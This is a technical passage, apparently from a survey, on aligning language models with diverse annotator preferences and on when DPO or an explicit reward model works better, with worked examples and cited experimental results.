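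For example, suppose half the annotators have a taste of 2 for formality and half have a taste of −2, and each chooses among one formal response and two informal ones that are each one unit less formal. Annotators who like formality choose the formal response 79% of the time, and the others choose it 6% of the time, for an average of 43%. If nobody cared about formality, the share would be 33%. About 210 annotators making one choice each would be enough to detect the difference.

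Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices of this kind determine the whole distribution of tastes, without assuming its shape. One choice per person suffices if there are enough people. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the conditions for preference data:

- Each annotator follows the logit formula when choosing among at least three responses.
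- The responses' features vary in every direction around zero. Small, local variation is enough.
- Tastes are independent of which prompts and responses an annotator sees.
- The moments of the distribution (the averages of its powers) don't grow too quickly.

Normal distributions meet the last condition, that the distribution is determined by its moments. Allen and Rehbeck point out in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* that lognormal distributions do not, because other distributions can have all the same moments.

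Allen and Rehbeck also discuss fixed intercepts, which are advantages an option has for everyone, whatever its other features. For logit models with random tastes, the derivatives that the proof relies on are nonzero for almost all values of these intercepts. An intercept can even make pairwise choices informative. Suppose annotators are paid for choosing a, and the payment is worth one unit of utility to each of them. If nobody cares about formality, a wins 73% of the time. If, before the payment, half the annotators have a gap of 2 in favour of a and half have a gap of 2 against it, a wins 61% of the time. Pairwise choices can then distinguish the evenly divided population from the indifferent one, but only because the payment is worth the same to everyone.

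The first condition is the hardest to defend. If the two informal responses share noise, the formal one will win more than a third of the choices even when nobody cares about formality. Allen and Rehbeck show that we can learn a lot without assuming logit noise. When the same tastes apply to every response, the second derivatives of a response's choice probability at zero are

(a constant that depends on the noise) × E[θ_j · θ_k]

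for each pair of features j and k. The constant cancels from the ratio of any two derivatives, so the choices reveal, for example, whether tastes for formality have a larger mean square than tastes for brevity. Knowing one such average in advance fixes all the others. The constant must not be zero, which rules out ordinary pairs, and the noise must not depend on tastes or features. The method therefore tolerates responses with correlated noise, but not noise that becomes more correlated as responses become more alike.

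### Training one policy per type

To use choices among three responses, Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO, which trains a separate policy for each annotator type. The developer chooses the number of types, and the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, based on the type's estimated share of the population and how well its policy predicts the annotator's choices.
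2. Retrain each type's policy with the DPO loss, weighting each annotator's records by these probabilities, and update the shares.

With three responses, the logit formula replaces the logistic function, and the β log Z(x) terms still cancel.

One experiment tested EM-DPO on phrases that describe personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Each simulated annotator belonged to one of three types and chose once from two or three phrases. Types 1 and 2 had exactly opposite tastes. For each type, the table shows how often the best trained policy ranked held-out phrases correctly.

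| | Type 1 (30%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A third option helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but not with type 3. Since types 1 and 2 cancel out, the population's mean taste is 0.4 times type 3's, and pairs already identify it. Ordinary DPO, which fits one policy to everyone, was the most accurate of the methods that weren't given the types.

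Even for the opposed types, accuracy stayed more than 17 points below DPO's accuracy with known types. The identification theorem assumes unlimited data, and EM-DPO can converge to a poor solution if its initial guesses are bad. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in each record, because choosing from three phrases rejects two instead of one.

### Repeated questions and the option to abstain

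Two explanations fit the earlier triangle equally well. In one, half the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for a, b and c, and the other half are indifferent. In the other, everyone has those rewards and a quarter of the labels are flipped. Asking the same person twice can distinguish the two explanations.

Annotators choose *a* over *c* 74.1% of the time, so two different annotators disagree 38% of the time. When the same annotator answers twice, the answers differ only 27% of the time, because annotators with preferences choose *a* 98.2% of the time and so usually repeat their choice. If flips caused the disagreement, both rates would be 38%. Having about 90 annotators answer twice would be enough to detect the difference, whereas the triangle test needed 375 judgements of each of three pairs and still couldn't identify the cause.

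In general, let p be an annotator's own probability of choosing a. Two answers from the same person differ with probability E[2p(1 − p)], and answers from different people differ with probability 2E[p](1 − E[p]). Subtracting one from the other gives

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = 2 · Var(p).

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this result and calculate how much remains unknown when each person answers only once. If 74.1% of answers favor one option, the rate at which people contradict themselves could be anything from 0% to 38%.

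They also consider people who have no preference or would rather not answer. Forced choices hide these people, so an even split could come from noisy annotators, from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or from people who picked at random because they had to pick something. An option to abstain reveals their share directly. If every indifferent annotator in the triangle abstained, 50% would abstain, 49.1% would choose a and 0.9% would choose c. The log-odds among those who chose would then be 4, which is the true gap for annotators with preferences.

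Researchers have to let annotators abstain to learn how many would, and repeat questions to learn how much of the remaining disagreement is stable. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both kinds of data to decide reliably whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalize the model or ask for more information. They tested the method only on synthetic data that matched their assumptions. Real annotators may remember their first answer, which would make noise look like a stable preference, and some may abstain to avoid a difficult comparison.

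Repeated comparisons measure variation in choice probabilities, not in utilities. An annotator who chooses option a 99% of the time looks almost identical to one who chooses it 99.99% of the time, although the second has twice the reward gap. Average utility therefore remains uncertain even when we know how much disagreement persists.

### Linking an annotator's choices

With enough choices from one person, we could estimate that person's tastes directly. In the linear model, the log-odds of each comparison give one equation in θ, so we need at least as many linearly independent comparisons as features. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which may have thousands of features. In another of their experiments, simulated annotators from four countries each answered 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan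 but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

Shirali and colleagues use as few as two choices per person to correct DPO approximately. If the mean reward gap is m and its variance across annotators is V, the population's choice probability is roughly

σ(m) + (1/2) · σ″(m) · V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO in effect keeps only σ(m). For a against c in the triangle, m is 2 and V is 4. The corrected formula gives 72%, compared with an actual 74% and an uncorrected 88%.

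To estimate V, they train a second model on pairs of choices by the same person. It predicts the probability that someone who makes one choice also makes another. Applying the model to the same comparison twice gives Var(p), and dividing by σ′(m)² gives an estimate of V. If the model generalizes well from different questions, nobody has to answer the same question twice. The estimate is approximate, and it is poor when disagreement is large. In the triangle, it gives V = 5.3, which lowers the predicted share to 67%. In a small simulation with three types, the correction still moved the policy away from a compromise that DPO favored and towards the responses with the highest average reward.

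Exact recovery is possible if every annotator type judges every pair. The method keeps only the records where all types agree. Since σ(u)/σ(−u) = exp(u), the odds that they all chose a rather than c are the exponential of the sum of their reward gaps. In the triangle, those odds are 0.982 × 0.5 to 0.018 × 0.5, or about 55 to 1. Taking the log gives a total gap of 4, and dividing by the two types gives the average gap of 2.

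This wastes a lot of data. Half the records in the example are unanimous, but with ten types, each evenly split on a pair, only one record in 512 would be. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that always finds the best policy and depends on the responses only through the trained and reference policies must ignore every record with a disagreement.

In their HH-RLHF experiment with three simulated types, the unanimous-only loss raised agreement with the average reward by 4.3 percentage points for both methods, to 71.7% for DPO and 93.9% for an explicit reward model. They resampled the labels for each pair until the types agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how discarding data would affect the results. As a less wasteful alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and using the average to relabel the data for DPO.

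### Response times

All these methods need more answers or a different question. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) instead record how long each choice takes. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference, so the response time adds information about the preference's strength that isn't in the choice itself.

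In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence accumulates as a random walk whose average speed, v, is here the difference in utility between the two responses. The person chooses a when the walk reaches an upper boundary at B and chooses b when it reaches −B. If we ignore how long the walk takes, the probability of choosing a is σ(2Bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. They count a choice of a as +1 and a choice of b as −1, multiply each by its weight, and average over people. The result is an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. For B = 1, a choice that takes 0.2 units of time gets a weight of 4. The weight falls to 1.0 at 0.5 units, 0.16 at one unit and 0.004 at two, so slow choices barely affect the average. Within this model, the method has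 a distortion of 1, which no method can guarantee from single choices alone.

The developer doesn't need to know B, because they can infer it from how often annotators make very fast choices. But the method requires everyone to have the same B, which amounts to assuming that everyone has the same noise scale. If a cautious annotator waits for more evidence, the method underestimates the strength of their preference. Reading time is also a problem, because the model covers only the time spent deciding, and an annotator may need minutes to read two long responses. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

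In a test on real data, 98 people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate was within about 4° of the target's direction, compared with 6° to 7° for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Both estimates are good, but the task had only two features. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so there is no comparable test on text.

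### Replacing data with assumptions

A developer who has only anonymous pairwise choices can still recover average preferences by making assumptions about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are distributed symmetrically around their mean, as in the normal distributions that economists often use. A majority then always favours the response with the higher average utility. Their sign estimator, like Manski's maximum score estimator, looks for the utilities that correctly predict the most choices. In practice, they replace that count with a smooth approximation that can be used to train a neural network.

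The sign estimator recovers the ranking by average utility. With linear rewards and enough near-ties, it also recovers the direction of mean taste. It doesn't recover the size, but a developer who tunes β doesn't need it. Like Manski's estimator, it converges slowly.

The symmetry assumption can fail badly. In the example where 70% of annotators have a taste of 1 and 30% have a taste of −5, a majority prefers the formal response when the difference in formality is large, even though the mean taste is negative. The assumption excludes small groups with unusually strong preferences, and those groups are often the reason for wanting average utility.

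Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 personas that GPT-4o-mini simulated from real people's survey answers. The personas' tastes were not symmetric. With 200,000 records, the angle between the estimated and true mean tastes was 41°, compared with 63° for a standard reward model. The estimator disagreed with the true average ranking about 8% of the time, compared with about 13% for the standard model. It also beat a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five types. That method improved on the standard model only with two types, possibly because more types left less data for each.

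Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, make a different assumption, that everyone ranks the responses in the same order and people differ only in how strongly they feel. They replace DPO's fixed β with a random positive number, so that

P(a over b) = E[σ(β · h)]

where h is the difference between the two responses' log ratios. Training fits the distribution of β, which is either lognormal or gamma, along with the policy.

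This model could represent the triangle's population if β were allowed to be zero for half the annotators. It can't represent a population in which some people like formality and others dislike it, because a positive β never reverses a preference. Averaging over β produces a single increasing function of h, so MixDPO is equivalent to DPO with a more flexible link function. It's impossible to tell from anonymous choices whether the variation comes from people, prompts or noise.

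Imai and colleagues trained the model Pythia-2.8B on three datasets. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows the win rates.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| MixDPO, lognormal | 59.6% | 41.2% | 71.7% |
| MixDPO, gamma | 62.3% | 47.6% | 58.2% |

The gains are largest on PRISM and Community Alignment, which were designed to include a variety of values. On Anthropic HH, the gamma version lost 11 points, and almost 17 with a second model, Llama-3.2-1B. Fitting β also changes how far the policy diverges from the reference policy. The comparison doesn't hold this divergence constant, so it could account for some of the gains and losses.

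Imai and colleagues interpret the variance of β as a measure of how much preferences vary within a dataset, and find that it is generally lowest for Anthropic HH. But doubling every log ratio and halving every β cuts the variance to a quarter without changing the predicted choices. The standard deviation of β divided by its mean would stay the same under this rescaling.

### Comparing the remedies

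Apart from the exceptions in the table, these methods recover utilities in units of the noise in each person's choices, so averaging across people still requires assuming that everyone is equally noisy.

| Remedy | Data needed | Main assumption | Quantity recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | Many single choices between responses with almost identical features | Linear rewards, with noise that doesn't depend on similarity | Mean taste |
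| Choices among three | One choice per person, with varied features | Each person follows the logit formula | Distribution of tastes |
| Repeated questions | Two answers from the same person about the same pair | The second answer doesn't depend on memory of the first | Stable variation in choice probabilities |
| Option to abstain | Single answers, including abstentions | People abstain only when they have no preference to report | Share of people without a preference |
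| Many choices per person | At least as many varied comparisons as features | Stable, linear rewards | That person's tastes |
| Linked choices | Two choices by each person | Moderate disagreement | Approximate average reward gaps |
| Unanimous records | A judgement of every pair from every type | Known types, each following Bradley–Terry | Average reward gaps |
| Response times | One choice and its decision time per person | Drift-diffusion model with a shared boundary | Average utility differences, on a scale set by the shared diffusion noise |
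| Sign estimator | Anonymous single choices | Tastes are symmetric around their mean | Ranking by average utility |
| MixDPO | Anonymous single choices | Everyone ranks responses in the same order | Shared reward and relative spread of strengths, if the chosen distribution is right |

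## Choosing between DPO and an explicit reward model

With no restrictions on the policy or the reward model, DPO produces the same policy as the older two-stage method of fitting an explicit reward model and then using reinforcement learning. In practice, the two methods' results differ because networks are limited, data are finite and optimization is imperfect.

### When the two methods are equivalent

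DPO and explicit reward modeling both fit a Bradley–Terry reward to the same choices by maximum likelihood. An unrestricted policy can express any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so both methods have the same best fit.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that this equivalence holds for any number of records and any coverage, as long as both methods can express the same rewards and the policy can reach the optimum. If the data allow several solutions, they are the same for both methods. In the earlier example, annotators compared a with b but never saw c, so a reward model could give c any score. The optimal policies for those scores are the same policies (3t, t, 1 − 4t) that minimize the DPO loss.

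Fitting an explicit reward model doesn't reveal the noise scale, separate flipped labels from indifference, or show how strongly a minority feels. When annotators disagree, both DPO and the explicit reward model rank responses by Borda count. Reinforcement learning generates new responses, but the reward model scores them, so this adds no new human judgements.

A larger reward model doesn't resolve disagreement either. Dong and colleagues show that richer features expose more inconsistent triangles, and prove that training the features together with the reward isn't guaranteed to find the best compromise.

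### When the policy cannot express the reward

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't represent every reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can express, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. Pukdee and colleagues found the same weighting when choices violate the Bradley–Terry model, but here it arises even though choices follow that model exactly, because the policy can't express the true reward.

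In their example, responses a, b and c have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third.

| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| a over c | 1 | βθ |
| b over c | 2 | −βθ |
| a over b | −1 | 2βθ |

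The first pair fits best with a positive θ and the other two with a negative one. Suppose annotators compare a with c w times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The DPO loss is lowest when

w · (σ(βθ) − σ(1)) + (σ(βθ) − σ(−2)) + 2 · (σ(2βθ) − σ(−1)) = 0.

The solution is positive once w exceeds about 3.6. DPO then makes a more likely than b, although b is the best response. The results for β = 1 are:

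| | Policy (a, b, c) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, w = 1 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, w = 10 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, w = 100 | 0.64, 0.10, 0.26 | 1.85 |
| Two-stage method, any w | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |

When the comparisons are lopsided, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data on every pair. Better coverage wouldn't help either, because the reference policy already produces every response equally often.

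The two-stage method fits the rewards without the policy's restriction. It applies that restriction only when maximizing average reward minus the KL penalty, so the comparison counts no longer matter. With an accurate reward, it also can't do worse than the reference policy, which is always available at zero penalty. An explicit reward model with too few parameters would lose this advantage because its fit would also depend on the counts.

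### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response, so that the implicit reward no longer has to fit the choices by itself. Without a constraint, training could fit the choices by adjusting only these numbers, leaving the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that would leave the two-stage solution unchanged, to a first approximation.

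In the example, a small increase in θ changes the average reward in proportion to the reward of a minus the reward of b. Adding the same amount to both rewards, or changing the reward of c, doesn't change the best θ. AuxDPO can therefore adjust a and b equally, and c by any amount. The gap between a and b must still come from the policy, so 2βθ = −1 regardless of the comparison counts.

With β = 1, this gives a policy of (0.19, 0.51, 0.31) and an average reward of 2.20. That reward is higher than any DPO result in the table but lower than the two-stage result, because the approximation is accurate only when the policy stays close to the reference. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and the two-stage method gives −0.053.

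For a language model, AuxDPO uses one adjustment for each response in the dataset and penalizes violations of the constraint. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects.

| | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

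The untrained model scored 25.4%. AuxDPO's gain is largest when the training data differ from the test. But the comparison includes only direct methods, so we don't know how close AuxDPO comes to the two-stage method on real data.

The theory also does not fully explain why the method works. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. In that case, the only way to satisfy the constraint can be to set every adjustment to zero, which is ordinary DPO. The results may therefore depend on how loosely the developer enforces the constraint.

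### A disputed condition for equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods differ even when the policy is unrestricted. They claim that the methods are equivalent if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β.

This condition requires the KL-optimal policy to make the preferred response more likely than the other one. It fails when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can then reduce its loss while the policy still favours that response, and that its updates become too weak to correct this.

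The optimal policy can favour the worse response under both methods. Suppose the reference policy gives a and b probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, annotators choose a 75% of the time, and β = 1. The log-odds of a under the reference policy are −2.20, which is below the threshold of −1.10, so the condition fails. The two-stage method triples the odds of a, which gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy.

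Yang and colleagues start from the optimal policy, raise the odds of the preferred response slightly and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the records in which the preferred response wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, b wins in a quarter of the records in this example, and including those records makes the loss rise. Their argument also never uses the failed condition, so it would apply equally to pairs that satisfy the condition. It demonstrates the familiar problem that the fitted gap grows towards infinity when choices never vary. Swamy and colleagues' theorem doesn't need the condition.

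The condition is still useful as a warning about the objective. A developer who finds (0.25, 0.75) unacceptable can reduce β, since β = 0.25 gives (0.9, 0.1) under either method. Yang and colleagues instead propose constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a reward for favouring the chosen response. In the DPO loss, this becomes a margin that the gap in implicit reward has to exceed:

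margin = γ · (1 / π_ref(y_w | x) + 1 / π_ref(y_l | x)).

If response a won every comparison used to set the margin and its true gap were still 1.10, γ = 0.1 would be enough to make the two responses equally likely. When the comparisons it lost are included, the same γ gives probabilities of (0.42, 0.58), so the paper's guarantee doesn't hold for noisy choices. The formula also can't be applied literally to long texts. A 100-token response with an average probability of one half per token has a total probability below 10⁻³⁰, which would make the margin enormous.

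Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. Length may explain much of this, because a long response usually has a lower total probability than a short one, whatever its quality. The reward gaps they use average only 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean that the better response wins 50.5% of the time, so these gaps may be on a different scale from the one the condition requires.

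CPO did perform well in the paper's experiments. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, its win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. Another experiment used a reference policy damaged by training on rejected responses from a fifth of the data. Starting from that policy, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.2% for DPO. These results suggest that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. The experiments include no two-stage training, so they don't test the claim about equivalence.

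### How implicit and explicit rewards generalize

A reward has to score responses that annotators never compared. In 2024, Yong Lin and colleagues reported that DPO's implicit reward ranked unfamiliar responses less accurately than an explicit reward model did. The result was surprising because both can be trained from the same language model with the same data and loss.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difference to how each reward is calculated. An explicit reward model applies a set of weights to the network's internal vector for the whole response. If those vectors stay fixed, a training update raises the score of any response whose vector is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. A paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar vector, so its score rises too.

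The implicit reward depends on the probability of each word. Suppose annotators choose the one-word answer "Yes" over "No", and we want to know how the model ranks "Sure" against "Nope". The log-odds between two words depend only on the output weights for those words and the internal vector for the prompt. If only the output weights can change, training adjusts the weights for "Yes" and "No" but not those for "Sure" and "Nope". The gap in implicit reward between the new words stays at zero, so the model can rank them no better than chance.

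Longer answers can do worse than chance. When two words fit the same context, raising the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other, so a paraphrase of a chosen response can lose reward.

Razin and colleagues tested this by asking models whether they agreed with statements. They wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards still ranked perfectly, but the implicit rewards ranked correctly only about 2% of the time. All the parameters could change during training, so the problem also occurs outside the simplified theory.

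They then used UltraFeedback to train rewards from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. They tested the rewards on new pairs, on the same test responses paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish, and on mathematics and code. They repeated this with RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
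| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does worse when the wording changes but the task stays the same. It can do better on a new task, as it did by almost ten points in the third row. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage, so a developer can't assume that explicit rewards generalize better in every respect.

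### Which model is too limited

The one-parameter example favours the two-stage method because it restricts the policy but not the reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse the other cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge each policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
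|---|---|---|
| **Policy can reach the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO reaches it; the two-stage method may not |
| **Policy cannot** | The two-stage method finds the best available policy; DPO may not | Either may be better |

DPO performs better than training with an explicit reward model when the reward model is more limited than the policy. A flexible policy can fit the choices directly, whereas the two-stage method first fits a reward model and then trains the policy on its distorted reward. If the policy and the reward model have exactly the same limits, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both by collecting comparisons of its own responses.

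Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. As predicted, online DPO did worse than the two-stage method when the policy was weak and better when the reward model was weak. However, the strong reward model was the true reward itself, which no real developer has.

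They also suggest that a weak reward model explains why Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that DPO could outperform PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model in that comparison started from GPT-2-Large and was trained for only three epochs.

### Simple rewards and complicated policies

A policy generates one token at a time, so its probabilities for each token have to account for how the response is likely to continue. A reward model only has to score the finished response. This can make the policy harder to learn, even when the two networks are the same size.

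Suppose a response gets 1.10 extra reward for citing a source. The reference policy cites a source in 90% of responses that begin "According to" and 10% of those that begin "Briefly". With β = 1, the optimal policy triples the weight of every response with a citation. This multiplies the total weight of responses that begin "According to" by 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 = 2.8, and the total weight of those that begin "Briefly" by 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The reward depends only on citations, but the policy must also change the probabilities of its first words, by amounts that depend on the reference policy.

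Shi and colleagues use a task with two-token responses to show how this can make DPO need more data. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, but the optimal policy generally depends on all of them. With n comparisons, the average squared error in the reward gaps is at least proportional to d/n for DPO, but can be proportional to k · log(d)/n for an explicit reward model. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO would need about 14 times as much data, ignoring constants.

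This advantage requires a method that exploits how simple the reward is. The bound of k · log(d)/n comes from an estimator that searches over sets of relevant features, which is usually impractical. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical estimator, but its error bound shrinks only as 1/√n. At the very large sample sizes where their lower bound on DPO's error applies, the practical estimator's bound may be no smaller than DPO's error.

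They also tested this experimentally by training DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward from the same starting model, on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. The explicit reward was more accurate when data were scarce.

### Why a second stage can help without new judgements

Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods while keeping as much as possible the same. They used Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and trained an explicit reward model on the same human choices as DPO, from the same starting model. They then generated 25 summaries for each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained on these new pairs with DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

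This online version clearly beat ordinary DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same choices, although nobody had supplied any new judgements. Doubling the number of passes through the original data didn't close the gap. Nearly tripling the prompts in the online stage barely changed the result, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the amount of generated data.

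Swamy and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple rewards more easily than the complicated policies those rewards imply. On this account, the two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it, searches only among policies that are optimal for a simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. They also prove that the two-stage method gives the same result as DPO would if DPO were restricted to those policies.

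Razin and colleagues found a limit to this explanation. They trained implicit and explicit rewards to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. But the policy that defines the implicit reward never generated a valid route.

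An implicit reward can do this because it depends on relative changes in probability. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, tripling the probability of every correct answer gives a reward gap of about 1.10 between correct and incorrect answers when β = 1, but the trained policy would still almost never find a correct one. The difficulty of generating good answers therefore doesn't explain why implicit rewards are often less accurate, but it could explain why policies trained with DPO perform worse.

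On either account, the second stage succeeds because of how networks generalize. Where the data has gaps, it relies on the assumption that the reward is simple, and generating more summaries cannot test whether annotators' preferences are simple too.

The extra stage may not always be necessary. In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues generated all the training summaries with the reference policy and had GPT-4o choose between them. One round of online training from the reference policy then did about as well as ordinary DPO. The online stage still helped when it started from the DPO-trained policy.

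### Costs and uses

DPO needs one training run on a fixed dataset. The two-stage method needs a reward model and then a reinforcement learning run that repeatedly generates and scores new responses. Gopalan and colleagues note that this second run is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the limits on each update. The reward model can need relatively little compute. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 project that used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

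After training, developers can still use an explicit reward model to filter data, choose the best of several responses or find prompts where its scores look wrong. They can use an implicit reward for the same tasks, but each score requires probabilities from two language models, and the scores are often less accurate.

The explicit reward also doesn't depend on β, so a developer can fit it once and train policies with several values. DPO needs a new run for each value, although each run is simpler. In theory, one DPO run is enough. If π is optimal for β, the optimal policy for β′ is proportional to

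π_ref · (π / π_ref)^(β/β′).

Sampling exactly from this policy would require summing over all possible texts. A developer could instead use the implicit reward in reinforcement learning, but would then lose DPO's main advantage, which is avoiding reinforcement learning.

A developer can also edit an explicit reward, for example by subtracting a penalty for length, but this can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

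Testing the edited reward on a fixed set of responses can't rule out this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction and a harmful one can produce the same scores on such a set, even if the true rewards are known. They recommend generating responses with the newly trained policy and checking both the feature the developer meant to correct and others, such as confidence and flattery.

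### Conditions that favour each method

DPO is a good first choice when annotators have compared recent responses from the reference policy, the comparisons are reasonably balanced, and the developer doesn't need a separate reward for anything else. It is also the better choice when the developer's budget only allows for a reward model much weaker than the policy.

An explicit reward model is more attractive when good responses are easier to recognize than to produce, when data are scarce, or when users' prompts will be phrased differently from those in the training data. It is also worth training if the developer plans to train several policies or try many values of β. These advantages depend on the reward model being accurate for the responses the policy generates during training.

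Before running reinforcement learning, a developer can fit an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward to the same pairs and compare their accuracy on three sets of held-out judgements: ordinary pairs, paraphrased pairs and pairs from a different kind of task. If the explicit reward model is more accurate on the kinds of responses that matter, the developer can use it to label fresh samples from the DPO policy and run one more round of DPO. The developer should then use fresh human judgements to check whether that round helped, comparing the policies from before and after it at a similar KL divergence from the reference policy.
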